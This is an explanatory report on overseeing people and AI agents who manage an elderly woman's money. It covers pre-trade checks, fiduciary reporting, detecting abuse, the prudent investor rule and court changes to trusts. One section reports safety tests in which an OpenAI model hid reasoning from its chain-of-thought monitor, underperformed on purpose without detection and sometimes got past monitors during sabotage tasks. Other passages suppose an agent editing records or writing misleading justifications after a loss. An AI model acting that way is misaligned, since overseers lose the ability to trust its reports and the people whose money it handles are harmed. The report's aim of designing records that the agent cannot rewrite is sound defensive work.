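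Two Sigma, a New York investment firm, had weak control over its investment models. The SEC (2025) found that employees had recognized vulnerabilities in some of the models by March 2019, and that the firm failed to address them reasonably. A later SEC complaint, *Quantitative Model Developer Charged with Defrauding Registered Investment Advisers* (2025), alleged that Jian Wu, who built models for the firm, secretly altered at least 14 of them between November 2021 and August 2023. Wu allegedly claimed the altered models were original when they copied other models' forecasts, which raised his pay by millions of dollars.

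The SEC alleged that the model changes caused at least $165 million of harm to some clients. Two Sigma repaid that amount and agreed to pay $90 million in penalties, which also settled a separate whistleblower charge. An altered model's trades can stay within every client's limits, so a compliance engine may not detect the change. A firm also needs to restrict who can change a model and have a second person approve each change. Changes to an AI agent's model and standing instructions need the same controls.

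### Putting the check outside an AI agent

A pre-trade check suits AI agents because it tests the order regardless of why the agent placed it. The agent might have misread Ruth's instructions, a fraudster might have tricked it, or its provider might earn commission on the food company's shares. In each case, a $5,000 purchase would raise her holding to 5.33 percent, and the engine would block it. Like withheld access and card networks' spending controls, the check works without the threat of a lawsuit.

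The first condition is that the AI agent must not be able to change the rules or the data behind them. At Western Asset, a new label was enough to get around a ban that was still in place. An AI agent with permission to clean up security records could do the same while trying to clear an error message. It should therefore be unable to edit classifications, prices, holdings or limits, and should send any correction it proposes to someone else.

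Every route to the market must also pass through the check. A 2010 SEC rule, *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access*, already requires American brokers with access to an exchange to keep their risk controls under their own "direct and exclusive control", with limited exceptions. When the SEC proposed the rule, it said the controls would have to run automatically before orders reached the exchange. This requirement effectively banned "naked" access, in which a customer's orders skip the broker's checks.

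The rule covers brokers' controls, not a household's limits, so Ruth would have to arrange the second condition herself. If her AI agent also had the password to an account at another broker, a $30,000 limit at each would let it buy $60,000 of the food company's shares in total. To prevent this, she could give the agent access to only one account, or use a service that adds up her holdings at both brokers before releasing an order.

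Even a check that meets both conditions will let through bad trades that break no rule. Suppose the AI agent sells and rebuys $20,000 of a share fund every trading day, and each round trip costs $20. The portfolio never breaks a limit, but over 250 trading days Ruth loses $5,000. Better Regulation reproduces a rule for repetition in algorithmic trading, under which the trading system shuts off after a set number of repeated executions until a designated member of staff turns it back on. A household version could stop the AI agent after three round trips in a month and have Ruth or Daniel review its trades.

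## Keeping accounts and detecting financial abuse

Daniel can review what an AI agent or a manager does for Ruth, but after she loses capacity, somebody also has to review Daniel and needs to see what he has done with her money. The three kinds of delegation differ widely in what they require a fiduciary to report.

| | Agent under a power of attorney | Trustee | EU portfolio manager |
|---|---|---|---|
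| When | On request, within 30 days | At least once a year | Usually every three months, and after a 10 percent fall |
| To whom | The principal and a short list of others | The beneficiaries | The client |
| What | Receipts, payments and transactions | Property, debts, receipts, payments and the trustee's fees | Holdings, costs, trades and performance against the benchmark |

### Why Claire cannot simply ask Daniel for the records

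The *Uniform Power of Attorney Act* requires Daniel to keep records unless Ruth's power of attorney excuses him. Under section 114(h), he has to disclose them only if a court orders it or if he is asked by Ruth, a guardian, a conservator, another fiduciary acting for her, a government agency that protects vulnerable adults or, after her death, her executor. Being Ruth's daughter does not entitle Claire to see them.

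If the agency asks on March 1, Daniel has until March 31. He can take another 30 days, until April 30, if he explains in writing why he needs them.

NCCUSL kept the list short to protect Ruth's financial privacy. While she has capacity, she should decide who learns about her psychiatrist's bills or a loan to her son. To balance this, section 116 lets many more people, including Claire, ask a court to review Daniel's conduct. Besides relatives and caregivers, they include people named in Ruth's will, a bank that Daniel has asked to accept the power, and anyone else who shows enough interest in her welfare. NCCUSL concedes in its comment that a petition may often be the only way to detect and stop abuse of an incapacitated principal.

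A petition is a poor way to detect abuse, because Claire would have to suspect Daniel before she had seen a single bank statement. She could also report her worry to adult protective services, which can demand the records itself. Ruth could spare her both steps by adding one sentence to the power of attorney that requires Daniel to send Claire copies of every statement each quarter.

### Trustees and revocable trusts

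A trustee must report even if no one requests it. Section 813 of the Uniform Trust Code requires a report at least once a year to the beneficiaries who can currently receive money. Maine's version, *Duty to inform and report*, also requires the trustee to keep beneficiaries reasonably informed of the facts they need to protect their interests. Reporting also helps an honest trustee, because beneficiaries usually have less time to sue over a transaction once the accounts have properly disclosed it.

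Beneficiaries can give up this protection. Under Wyoming's statute, reproduced in FindLaw's *Duty to inform and report*, a beneficiary may waive the reports and later withdraw the waiver for future reports.

Revocable trusts have a more serious gap. According to the Maine Legislature, the trustee owes reports only to the settlor while the settlor is alive, even after the settlor loses capacity. Once the settlor loses capacity, the trustee may report to a substitute instead, and FindLaw's copy of the Maine statute lists the settlor's agent under a durable power as a permitted substitute. If Ruth had made Daniel both her trustee and her agent, he might be able to satisfy the statute by reporting to himself. Anyone who gives one person both jobs should name someone else to receive the reports.

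### The 10 percent alert

Investment managers report most often. In the EU, they must send a statement at least every three months, according to *Client reports*, guidance from the Dutch financial regulator, the AFM. Under the UK version of the European Commission's regulation, a firm need not send a quarterly statement if the client can see valuations online and has looked at one during the quarter. But if Daniel signs in with Ruth's password, the firm may record that she has looked.

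EU managers must also warn a client whose portfolio has fallen 10 percent since the start of the reporting period, and again at each further 10 percent. According to Better Regulation's *Art. 62 of the MiFID II Delegated Regulation*, the warning is due by the end of the business day, and each 10 percent is measured from the starting value. If Ruth's portfolio began the quarter at $600,000, she would hear from the manager at $540,000 and again at $480,000. ESMA (2017) ruled out any agreement between firm and client to use a higher threshold.

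The alert can miss a slow decline because the count of losses restarts each period. If the portfolio fell 9 percent in each of four quarters, Ruth would lose 31 percent in a year and end with about $411,000 without receiving an alert. She would need to read the quarterly statements to notice.

The UK abolished the alert in January 2023, and the EU is likely to follow. The European Commission's *Commission welcomes agreement on the Retail investment Strategy* (2025) announced that EU lawmakers had reached a political agreement in December 2025 on new rules for small investors. ABBL, Luxembourg's banking association, reports that, to prevent panic selling, the deal removes the alert. Linklaters' *EU Retail Investment Strategy* expects most of the changes to apply from around the second quarter of 2029.

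The worry about panic is reasonable, since a frightened client may sell at the bottom. But Daniel or Claire could respond more calmly on Ruth's behalf if they were told about the loss. Ruth's investment policy statement can require a call after a 10 percent loss, whether or not the law does.

### Reconciling Ruth's bank account

Reports are useful only if someone compares them with independent records. For example, if Daniel sends Claire his accounts for the year with receipts for everything he spent, she can check them against the bank statement.

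| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Opening balance | $20,000 |
| Pension received | + $30,000 |
| Transfers from the portfolio | + $24,000 |
| Spending with receipts | − $54,000 |
| Expected closing balance | $20,000 |
| Closing balance on the bank statement | $14,000 |
| Difference to explain | $6,000 |

Claire should ask Daniel about the $6,000, which is not yet evidence of theft. She should also check the bank statement for payments that have no receipt. She might find one payment of $6,000 to a hearing-aid clinic, or twelve cash withdrawals of $500. She can confirm the clinic payment with a phone call. The withdrawals are harder to check, because Daniel may have paid a gardener in cash or kept the money, and none was large enough to stand out.

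A dishonest agent could make the figures agree. If Daniel added a fake $6,000 invoice for roof repairs, his documented spending would rise to $60,000 and the expected balance would fall to $14,000, matching the bank balance. Claire would have to check who received the payment and whether anyone had repaired the roof.

He could also take the money before it reached Ruth's bank account. Suppose he withdrew $30,000 from the portfolio, sent $24,000 to the bank account and kept $6,000. The bank account would balance, and only the investment manager's statement would show that $30,000 had left. Claire therefore needs to reconcile all the accounts together, checking that whatever leaves one arrives in another or goes to a payee she can identify.

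Even perfect accounts would not prove that Daniel spent the money for Ruth's benefit. He might have genuine receipts for $6,000 of restaurant meals that she never ate.

### What complaints to a public guardian can measure

In England and Wales, someone like Claire could take her doubts to a public official. The Office of the Public Guardian's *OPG annual report and accounts 2025 to 2026* (2026) records 13,183 concerns about agents and court-appointed deputies in the year to March 2026, 17 percent more than the year before. The office directed 9,538 of them to other services and accepted 3,645 for investigation.

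It closed 2,982 investigations during the year. Of these, 13 percent led to action in the Court of Protection, and 5 percent ended in an alternative to court, such as asking the agent to submit a revised account a few months later. The remaining 82 percent needed no further action, in some cases because the investigation itself had resolved the problem.

The office received about one concern for every 800 of the 10.6 million powers on the register, but this ratio does not measure the rate of financial abuse. Many people register two powers, one for money and one for health, and many agents have not yet begun to act. Some concerns are about care or about deputies, and the count leaves out abuse that nobody noticed or reported. The office's oversight ends when the principal dies, so it cannot investigate a theft that executors discover afterward.

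Trends are hard to interpret too. The Office of the Public Guardian's *OPG annual report and accounts 2023 to 2024* shows that investigations rose from 2,849 to 3,647 in the year to March 2024. In the latest year, the office accepted slightly fewer cases for investigation even though concerns rose, because it screened them more strictly and concentrated on large, complex cases. Comparisons between countries are also difficult. The Office of the Public Guardian (Scotland)'s *Investigations* shows 152 enquiries in the six months to September 2025. England and Wales have about 11 times Scotland's population but received more than 40 times as many concerns per month, and much of the gap probably reflects differences in what each office counts.

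The office's investigations are also slow, taking an average of 198 working days, up from 138 a year earlier and against a target of 70. If Daniel were taking $2,000 a month and nobody stopped him, Ruth would lose another $18,000 before an average investigation ended. However, the office assessed 97 percent of safeguarding risks within two working days, so it can identify urgent cases sooner.

### What surveys add, and whom they leave out

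Surveys can find abuse that nobody reported. The *National Elder Abuse Prevalence Study* (Australian Institute of Family Studies, 2021) surveyed 7,000 people aged 65 or over by telephone. About 2.1 percent described financial abuse in the previous year. Around six in ten of those who had experienced any kind of abuse had not sought help, which suggests that complaints reveal only part of the problem.

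*Under the Radar* (2011), a New York study, compared interviews with the case records of agencies that help older people. It estimated that for every case of financial exploitation the agencies knew about, about 44 went unrecorded. Neither study measured abuse by agents in particular, and the New York definition covered many kinds of theft and deception, so the British figures shouldn't be multiplied by 44.

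Interviews also tend to miss the people at greatest risk from an agent. The Australian survey excluded care home residents and people too cognitively impaired to be interviewed. A survey like this would exclude Ruth at about the time she could no longer check Daniel's work.

Lawyers see a different set of cases. Boxx called abuse of durable powers "an admittedly rare occurrence" in 2001, citing a 1995 survey of trust and estate lawyers. But such a survey may miss cases like that of a son who downloads a form and empties his mother's account without ever meeting a lawyer. The evidence supports the view that most agents are honest, but it gives no reliable figure for how many are not.

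### The usual signs and who sees them

Abuse often comes to light through someone outside the family. The Office of the Public Guardian describes a case in which a local authority reported that agents were neglecting the principal's care and making large gifts from the principal's money. The agents failed to provide accounts, so the office obtained records from the financial institutions, which showed that the principal was in debt. Neglect had also led to serious injuries. The court revoked both powers of attorney and appointed a professional deputy.

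Unpaid care fees are a common warning sign because the care home notices them quickly, but they can have an innocent cause. In another case, a care home served an eviction notice after the agents stopped paying and failed to provide financial information. The office found no abuse. The agents had been too overwhelmed to decide whether to sell the principal's house or defer the fees against its value. With help, they chose to defer the fees, and the eviction notice was withdrawn.

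The office now begins such cases by telling the agents about the unpaid fees and asking them to act, rather than immediately opening a full investigation. This is sensible when an agent is merely disorganized, but it also warns a dishonest one.

Ruth's care home would notice missed fees, her bank would notice a new payee or repeated cash withdrawals, and Claire would notice that Ruth had no winter coat. An agent who pays the care home on time but steals $500 a month might alarm none of them. Claire can improve her chances of detecting abuse by telling the care home and the bank whom to call if they notice a problem, although the bank may have to withhold account details from her.

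### Registers and compulsory accounts

In *Elder Abuse*, the Australian Law Reform Commission (2017) recommended a national online register of enduring powers, to be set up once the states agreed on consistent laws and a model document. It also recommended that the law require agents to keep basic records. Like the English register, this register would help a bank spot false authority but not the misuse of real authority.

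The 1964 American model act required an agent to provide accounts when the authority ended, and earlier if the document or the approving judge required it. As Boxx recounts, the later uniform acts dropped this duty too.

Courts still supervise the people they appoint. In England and Wales, deputies must file annual reports with the Office of the Public Guardian, and the protected person pays for the supervision. The Office received reports in an average of 31 working days, within its target of 40. It then took 22 working days to review each one, against a target of 15, because it had too few staff for a growing caseload. A theft in January could therefore go unreviewed until mid-March the following year.

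In the United States, guardians have stolen from the people in their care when courts collected accounts but did too little with them. *Guardianships* (US Government Accountability Office, 2010) examined 20 cases in which guardians had stolen or improperly obtained a total of $5.4 million from 158 people. In 12 of the cases, the courts had failed to oversee the guardians after appointing them. The cases show that appointment by a court is not enough to prevent abuse. Because they were chosen for having involved abuse, they do not show how common it is or how many thefts accounts prevented.

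A fair test would require some agents to file accounts, then compare their principals' losses with those of similar people whose agents did not file. Comparing today's deputies with ordinary agents would not settle the question, because courts often appoint deputies in harder cases and supervision uncovers more wrongdoing.

Extending annual reports to every power of attorney would also overwhelm the reviewers. England and Wales have about 160 registered powers for each case under supervision. Even if only one power in ten were in use, the office would have to review about 16 of them for each case it now supervises. Honest families would have to fill in forms that nobody had time to read. It would be better for the same staff to review a random sample of accounts and every account with a large unexplained difference.

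### How much privacy Ruth has to give up

Ruth can get much of the benefit without showing her finances to the family. She could have the bank send full statements directly to an accountant, since Daniel could edit a copy. The accountant would tell Claire only about differences above $1,000 that Daniel could not explain. The checks would cost $400 a year, so finding one missing $6,000 would pay for 15 years of them.

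It also matters when the reports start. If they start only when Ruth loses capacity, someone may first have to prove that she has lost it, as with a springing power. If they start now, Ruth gives up some privacy while she can still watch Daniel herself, but she can also see whether the arrangement works, correct the accountant's mistakes and end it if she dislikes it.

### Reading an AI agent's logs

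An AI agent can easily record every payment it makes and every web page it opens, and it will not lose receipts. But even a complete log won't protect Ruth unless someone reads it.

Suppose again that the AI agent makes 200 payments a month. A simple program could compare each one with an invoice and a list of known payees, and find that 190 match. Claire would then read the other ten. She should also check ten of the matching payments at random, because a payment can match a fake invoice. If one of the 190 were false every month, she would have about a 5 percent chance of finding it each month and a 48 percent chance of finding at least one in a year.

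The log may also contain the AI agent's reasons. Many models write out intermediate steps, called a "chain of thought", before they act. Companies monitor this text to catch unintended or unauthorized actions, according to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture alarms* (2026). In GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, part of the reasoning is not in ordinary language, so it is harder for people to follow. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that the first press report about this design caused undue alarm and that the company had limited the design's use.

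OpenAI's own tests still give a reason for caution. Its *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra had lower "monitorability" (how well a monitor can detect misconduct) than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over what it wrote in its chain of thought and was less likely to include incriminating information. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without detection, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors while carrying out sabotage tasks.

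These results come largely from tests in which people instructed the model to hide, so they do not show that Astra would conceal a payment from Ruth. OpenAI also found the model better than its predecessor at staying within its authorized scope, and in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks it received roughly half as many flags for serious misconduct.

However, flags can also fall because the monitor has become worse at spotting misconduct. If an old model and a new one each misbehaved 100 times, and the monitor caught 80 cases from the old model but only 40 from the new one, flags would halve with no improvement in behavior. OpenAI's other tests make a real improvement the more likely explanation, but the company concluded that auditors need methods beyond reading the chain of thought.

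For Ruth's money, the best alternative is a record that the AI agent did not write. Suppose the agent reports paying the care home its monthly $7,500. The bank's record shows which account received the money, and the care home can confirm that it arrived. The payment tool can separately record the account number and amount that the AI agent submitted. If the bank's record shows a different account, Claire can find the problem without interpreting the model's reasoning. The public guardian's investigators similarly went to the banks after the human agents failed to produce accounts.

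The AI agent should have no permission to edit or delete these records. It also needs its own login, or Daniel could blame the software for a transfer he had made himself.

Claire can still use the AI agent's explanation to decide what to check. If the agent reports that the care home has changed its bank account, she can call the home to confirm.

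## Judging an investment manager's decisions and results

Suppose Ruth's portfolio loses $54,000 in a year. Claire can confirm from the accounts that nobody stole the money, but she won't know whether the manager invested it badly. Any portfolio of that size with 30 percent in shares would have lost about that much if share prices had fallen by 30 percent. Courts have judged trustees' losses for about three centuries, and they now look mainly at how the trustee made the decision.

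### From approved lists to prudence

English courts at first told trustees what to buy. After the South Sea Bubble, a boom in one company's shares that collapsed in 1720, the Court of Chancery settled on a list of investments it presumed to be proper. *The Prudent Investor Rule and Market Risk* (Schanzenbach and Sitkoff, 2017) describes how English and American statutes later adopted such lists, which favored government bonds and first mortgages and usually left out shares.

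A list is easy to follow and check, but it guards against only one kind of loss. A government may repay a $100,000 bond in full after 20 years, but with 3 percent annual inflation the money will buy only what $55,000 buys today.

The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court rejected the list in 1830, in *Harvard College & Massachusetts General Hospital v. Amory*. A Boston merchant had left $50,000 in trust for his wife, with the capital to go afterward to Harvard College and Massachusetts General Hospital. The trustees chose manufacturing and insurance shares, which fell, and the two institutions wanted the trustees to make up the loss. Justice Putnam refused. He pointed out that government credit had suffered badly in the last war and that land values fluctuate too: "Do what you will, the capital is at hazard." He therefore held that a trustee should observe how prudent people manage their own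 long-term savings, considering both income and safety. If trustees had to repay losses they hadn't caused by neglect, he reasoned, no prudent person would take the job.

New York limited trustees to government and real estate securities, according to *Legal Investment for Trust Funds*, and most states gave up their lists of permitted investments only in the mid-twentieth century. Judges then gradually restored similar restrictions by labeling whole classes of investment "speculative". They also judged each investment separately, so a trustee with 20 holdings could be liable for the one that failed even if gains on the other 19 exceeded the loss. Diversifying therefore gave a trustee more chances to be sued.

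Hindsight can distort how courts judge investment decisions. In 1931 a New Jersey court blamed executors for not selling shares immediately after a death in August 1929, because it was "common knowledge" that a crash was almost sure to occur. But few people would have paid August's prices if that had been common knowledge.

### What the modern rule requires

The Uniform Prudent Investor Act of 1994 replaced this approach, and by 2006 every state had adopted it or something similar. The Maine Legislature's *An Act to Reform the Standard of Fiduciary Prudence* (1995) reproduces much of its text and official comments. The uniform act does not forbid any type of investment outright. A court asks whether the whole portfolio suited the trust, and the trustee must normally diversify.

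The right amount of risk depends on what the money is for. The comments contrast a trust for "an elderly widow of modest means" with one accumulating wealth for a rich young heir. A 20 percent fall might force the widow's trustee to sell shares at low prices to pay her bills, while the heir can wait for prices to recover.

The duty to diversify has exceptions. Suppose a trust owns shares that were bought for $50,000 and are now worth $300,000. If gains are taxed at 20 percent, selling all the shares would incur $50,000 in tax, which might outweigh the benefit of spreading the risk. A family may also want to keep its business.

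Professionals face a higher standard than amateurs. If Daniel were a trustee, a court would compare him with a prudent amateur, but it would compare a trust company with a prudent professional. By the same reasoning, a provider that advertises its AI agent as an expert investor should have to meet an expert's standard.

Section 7 of the act, in the version published by the Wisconsin Legislature, allows a fiduciary to incur only costs that are "appropriate and reasonable" for the assets, the purposes and the fiduciary's own skills. A trust company that already employs investment staff would therefore need a good reason to pay an outside firm for the same work.

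Older law often barred trustees from delegating investment decisions. Section 9 of the *Uniform Prudent Investor Act* allows it. Under the version in the Texas Property Code (2003), the trustee must use care in choosing the agent, setting the terms and periodically reviewing the agent's work. A trustee who does this is generally not liable for the agent's mistakes, because the agent owes the trust a duty of care. An AI agent owes no such duty, so a trustee who relies on one should either remain liable for its choices or hire a firm that accepts liability for them.

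Section 8 requires a court to judge the trustee by the facts at the time of the decision, not by hindsight. The official comment in the Colorado Revised Statutes' *Reviewing compliance* (1995) states that "Trustees are not insurers". The New Hampshire General Court's *Reviewing Compliance* goes further by providing that a return below an index is not evidence of a breach. That rule is sensible for a bad year, but it is harder to defend if an index fund trails its index every year by the amount of an excessive fee, since anyone could have predicted that shortfall.

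### How a riskier asset can make a portfolio safer

The case for judging the whole portfolio is partly mathematical. Suppose bonds have a volatility of 6 percent and shares 16 percent, where volatility measures how far returns typically stray from their average in a year. Suppose also that their correlation, which measures how closely they move together on a scale from −1 to 1, is 0.1, so they are almost unrelated.

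The volatility of a mix is the square root of:

(bond share × 6)² + (stock share × 16)² + 2 × 0.1 × (bond share × 6) × (stock share × 16)

If Ruth holds only bonds, the answer is 6 percent. If she moves 10 percent of her money into shares, the three terms are 29.16, 2.56 and 1.73. They add up to 33.45, and the square root is about 5.8 percent. The table also shows the returns Ruth's manager expects, 8 percent for shares and 4 percent for bonds.

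| Portfolio in shares | Expected return | Volatility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 percent | 4.0 percent | 6.0 percent |
| 10 percent | 4.4 percent | 5.8 percent |
| 20 percent | 4.8 percent | 6.0 percent |
| 30 percent | 5.2 percent | 6.7 percent |
| 75 percent | 7.0 percent | 12.2 percent |

The first 10 percent in shares lowers the risk because shares often rise when bonds fall, or at least don't fall with them. Under the old approach, a judge could have looked only at the shares, the riskiest thing Ruth owned, and made her trustee pay for any loss on them.

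The result depends on the correlation between shares and bonds. With a correlation of 0.6, the same move would raise volatility to about 6.5 percent. At these volatilities, adding a few shares reduces risk only if the correlation is below 0.375. Correlations also change, and in 2022, for example, shares and bonds both fell sharply. A trustee who relied on a reasonable estimate of 0.1 would still have acted prudently, because section 8 protects trustees whose honest and careful forecasts turn out to be wrong.

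### Kodak and J.C. Penney

Rodney Janes, a businessman and former New York state senator, died in 1973. He left $2.5 million in shares, about 71 percent of that in Eastman Kodak, and most of his estate was to support his 72-year-old widow. *Matter of Janes* (New York Court of Appeals, 1997) describes how little thought the bank in charge of the estate gave to this. On August 9, 1973, one of its officers recommended selling 800 of the 13,232 Kodak shares to raise cash and keeping the rest for the time being. The bank discussed the investments with Mrs. Janes once, in September. She had never had a job or any business training, and the bank did not tell her enough to make an informed decision.

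Kodak then traded at about $139. It fell to $63 by the end of 1974 and $40 by March 1978.

The bank argued that Kodak was a leading company which many advisers recommended, and that failing to diversify was not enough to make the bank liable. The court disagreed, even though it applied the older prudent person rule. It did not treat every concentrated holding as imprudent, but it required more than a company's good reputation to justify one.

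The trial judge had ordered the bank to pay $6,080,269, based on what the money would have earned in the bank's own diversified share fund. The appeal courts reduced this to $4,065,029 because they counted only the capital lost. With interest, the reduced award was still more than the Kodak shares had been worth when Janes died.

The bank's neglect was visible in August 1973, so the court did not need hindsight to find it. But the damages depended heavily on the sale date the court chose. The share price fell about $30 between September and the end of that year. A deadline in late December would have reduced the loss by about $340,000 on the 11,320 shares the bank still held in 1980.

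Other Kodak cases show how much the outcome depends on the trustee's conduct. In the New York Courts' *Matter of Hunter*, a trustee had no plan to diversify and had ignored its own internal limits on holding one company's shares. The New York Appellate Digest's *Trustee Was Not Negligent In Its Management of Three Trusts* reports the opposite result, a finding of no negligence, for another trustee whose trusts also began with Kodak shares.

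A trustee who thought carefully about a decision may need to prove it decades later. In December 1973, JP Morgan's predecessor began managing a trust that held 28,640 shares of J.C. Penney, a department store chain. It sold roughly a tenth of them each year and had sold 93 percent by October 1983. When the beneficiary died in 2020, his son objected that the bank had sold the shares too slowly.

*In the Matter of the James M. McDonald III Trust* (2026), a New York Appellate Division case, concerned a bank's management of shares. The bank's main evidence was a handwritten investment diary, which recorded purchases and sales but only two reviews in the period at issue: "Initial Review" in 1973 and "Reviewed for losses" in 1982. The judges found that the bank might have managed the shares prudently, but that the notes were also consistent with its having applied a standard ten-year plan and barely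 looked at it again. They therefore refused to dismiss the claim, though they did not decide that the bank had done anything wrong. The bank's expert said that the industry did not expect detailed records of such decisions, which may be true, but the lack of records left the bank with little evidence to show the court.

### What trustees did with their new freedom

Trustees bought more shares once the reform allowed it. Sitkoff and Schanzenbach (2010), in *The Prudent Investor Rule and Trust Asset Allocation*, studied banks and other institutional trustees from 1986 to 1997. After a state adopted the new rule, these trustees held about 1.5 to 4.5 percentage points more of their portfolios in shares. The reform explains roughly 10 to 30 percent of the total increase in the period. The rest had other causes, possibly including a general change in how professionals invested.

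After the 2008 financial crisis, critics such as Hofri argued that the rule had encouraged trustees to hold too many shares. Some wanted to bring back approved lists. Schanzenbach and Sitkoff (2017) tested part of this criticism by comparing banks with different average trust sizes. Small trusts usually have less room for losses. The banks with the smallest average trusts did not increase their shareholdings after the reform, which suggests that trustees considered how much risk a trust could bear.

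Schanzenbach and Sitkoff also looked for signs of rebalancing, which means selling what has risen, or buying what has fallen, to restore the planned mix of investments. Although trusts held more shares after the reform, their year-end values did not follow the stock market's full-year returns more closely. They did become more closely related to the market's returns from January to September, as they would if trustees sold some shares after a rise and before the year ended. In falling markets the link with full-year returns remained strong, perhaps because trustees needed their cash to pay beneficiaries.

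These are averages for whole banks, so they cannot show whether any one widow's trust held too many shares. Schanzenbach and Sitkoff also decline to say what the best mix would have been. Still, their results count against bringing back the lists, which would stop trustees from matching risk to the beneficiary.

### Whether a good record predicts good results

A manager can meet the legal standard of prudence and still not be worth the fee. In SPIVA, a regular comparison of funds and indexes by S&P Dow Jones Indices, about 65 percent of actively managed funds that invested in large American companies trailed the S&P 500 in 2024. Over the 15 years to the end of 2024, most funds trailed their indexes in every category of American shares.

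Choosing a manager with a good record does not solve the problem. *The Selection and Termination of Investment Management Firms by Plan Sponsors* (Goyal and Wahal, 2008) examined the decisions of about 3,400 pension plans and similar clients between 1994 and 2003. These clients tended to hire managers who had recently beaten their benchmarks by a wide margin, but the managers did not keep doing so. When a client replaced a manager, the new one did no better than the old one would have done. A client who dismisses a manager after a bad year, or after longer underperformance as Unilever did with Mercury, may therefore pay to change firms without getting better results.

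One reason is that luck takes a long time to average out. Suppose a skilled manager beats the index by 1 percentage point a year on average, but the yearly gap typically varies by 5 points. After *n* years, the uncertainty in the average gap is 5 ÷ √*n*. By a common statistical test, the average gap should be at least twice its uncertainty to count as skill, which would take 100 years. And if 1,000 managers with no skill each had an even chance of beating the index every year, about 31 would beat it five years in a row and could advertise that record.

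Costs, unlike skill, are known in advance. Suppose the $500,000 family trust earns 6 percent a year before costs and pays nothing out. After 20 years, it will hold about $1.46 million if annual costs are 0.5 percent, or about $1.21 million if they are 1.5 percent. The trustee can reduce costs by choosing a cheaper fund, without accusing anyone of dishonesty or proving that a manager lacks skill.

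### Managers who gamble, cheat or believe their own advice

Pay can give a manager a reason to take risks that do nothing for the client. Investors put a great deal of money into funds with excellent yearly results but withdraw much less from funds with poor ones, as Chevalier and Ellison note in *Risk Taking by Mutual Funds as a Response to Incentives* (1997). Suppose a fund charges 1 percent a year, and a risky bet is equally likely to attract $30 million of new money or drive away $5 million. On average, the bet raises the manager's yearly fees by $125,000, even if it has no expected benefit for the clients. Chevalier and Ellison compared funds' holdings in September and December and found that managers changed their funds' risk toward the end of the year in line with these incentives.

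A public ranking of AI agents by three-month returns would reward their providers for the same kind of gamble. A flat fee would reduce the incentive, though a provider would still want to attract new customers. Ranking agents by whether they kept to each user's risk limit would also help.

Some advisers are dishonest. Egan, Matvos and Seru (2019) found in *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* that about 7 percent of American advisers had a record of misconduct. These advisers were five times as likely as the average adviser to offend again. About half lost their jobs after the misconduct, but many soon found work at another firm in the industry. Clients can protect themselves by checking an adviser's disciplinary record, which is a far better warning than a year of poor returns.

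But many advisers give bad advice because they believe it. *The Misguided Beliefs of Financial Advisors* (Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero, 2021) compared what Canadian advisers bought for clients with what they bought for themselves. The advisers traded often, chased recent winners and chose expensive funds in their own accounts too. After costs and an adjustment for risk, they lost about 3 percent a year, much like their clients. They kept buying these funds after leaving the industry, which suggests they weren't doing it only to make their advice look sincere.

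An adviser like this would recommend the same funds without a commission, so banning commissions would not improve the advice. Ruth needs someone to test the advice itself, or a rule that limits the harm bad advice can do, such as her requirement for diversified funds.

### Testing an AI agent's investment beliefs

An AI agent that earns no commission could still favor investments because they have recently done well, since models learn from a great deal of writing by people who do the same. A provider can test for this by describing two funds with the same costs and holdings, one of which returned 20 percent last year and the other 5 percent, and then swapping the returns. If the agent prefers whichever fund did better, it is chasing performance, and a promise of loyalty in the provider's contract will not change that.

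Testing whether an AI agent can beat the market is much harder. In late 2025 the company Nof1 gave six AI models $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrency derivatives for a little over two weeks. Two made money and four lost money. The results are almost no evidence of skill, because each model had only one account and the period was so short. Running 100 copies of each model would show how consistent its choices were, but all the copies would face the same two weeks of prices.

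Testing on old prices provides more years of data, but a model trained on text from 2025 may have been trained on reports of which shares rose in 2020. *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?* (Li, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested trading strategies built on language models over two decades and more than 100 shares. The advantages reported in earlier, narrower tests largely disappeared. The strategies took too little risk when markets rose and too much when they fell. Any information about those years in the training text should have improved the results, which makes the poor performance more convincing. Newer models may do better, but their providers should have to show it on prices from after the models were trained.

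Until then, Ruth has more reason to judge an AI agent by its process, as a court would judge a trustee. That judgment depends heavily on the record, as the J.C. Penney case shows. An AI agent would not leave a note as bare as "Initial Review", but it could write ten pages of plausible analysis after a trade had lost money.

As with payments, Claire needs a record that the agent cannot rewrite. Before each large trade, Ruth's broker could store the agent's forecast of how the trade would change the portfolio's risk, along with the estimates behind it. If the agent had assumed a correlation of 0.1 when the available data suggested 0.6, Claire would have found a mistake made before any money was lost.

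## Changing instructions that have become obsolete

A trustee can follow instructions and still harm the beneficiaries. Suppose Claire and Daniel's father put $200,000 of shares in his furniture company into their trust and forbade the trustee to sell them, "so that my children always have an income". The shares then paid $10,000 a year, but the company is now losing money, pays no dividends and may soon fail. If the trustee obeys the ban, the children will go without the income their father wanted to protect.

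If he were alive, the trustee could ask him. Section 411 of the Uniform Trust Code (reproduced with its official comments by the Kansas Judicial Council) allows a settlor and all the beneficiaries together to change even an irrevocable private trust. Since he is dead, Claire and Daniel would generally need to agree and persuade a court that the change does not conflict with a material purpose of the trust. A court can also act under either of two older doctrines, equitable deviation and cy-près.

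### What a court has to find

Under equitable deviation, a court changes the terms of a trust to serve its purpose. Massachusetts has enacted the uniform code's test in *Mass. General Laws c.203E § 412*, which lets a court change the terms or end the trust if, because of circumstances the settlor did not anticipate, doing so will further the trust's purposes. As far as practicable, the court must follow what the settlor would probably have wanted. Section 66 of the Restatement (Third) of Trusts sets a similar test. Tait (2015), in *The Secret Economy of Charitable Giving*, quotes the official comment that courts should use this power to "modify inopportune details" to serve the settlor's broader aims. The ban on selling in the father's trust is such a detail, since his broader aim was to provide income for his children.

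Cy-près, from the Norman French for "as near as possible", applies only to charitable gifts and lets a court change the purpose itself. Under section 413 of the code, as enacted in the Montana Legislature's *Montana Code Annotated 2023* (2023), the original purpose must have become unlawful, impracticable, impossible to achieve or wasteful. The court then redirects the money to fit the settlor's charitable purposes. *Restricted Charitable Gifts* gives the example of a fund for curing a disease after someone has found the cure. A purpose may become wasteful if an endowment comes to produce far more income than the purpose needs.

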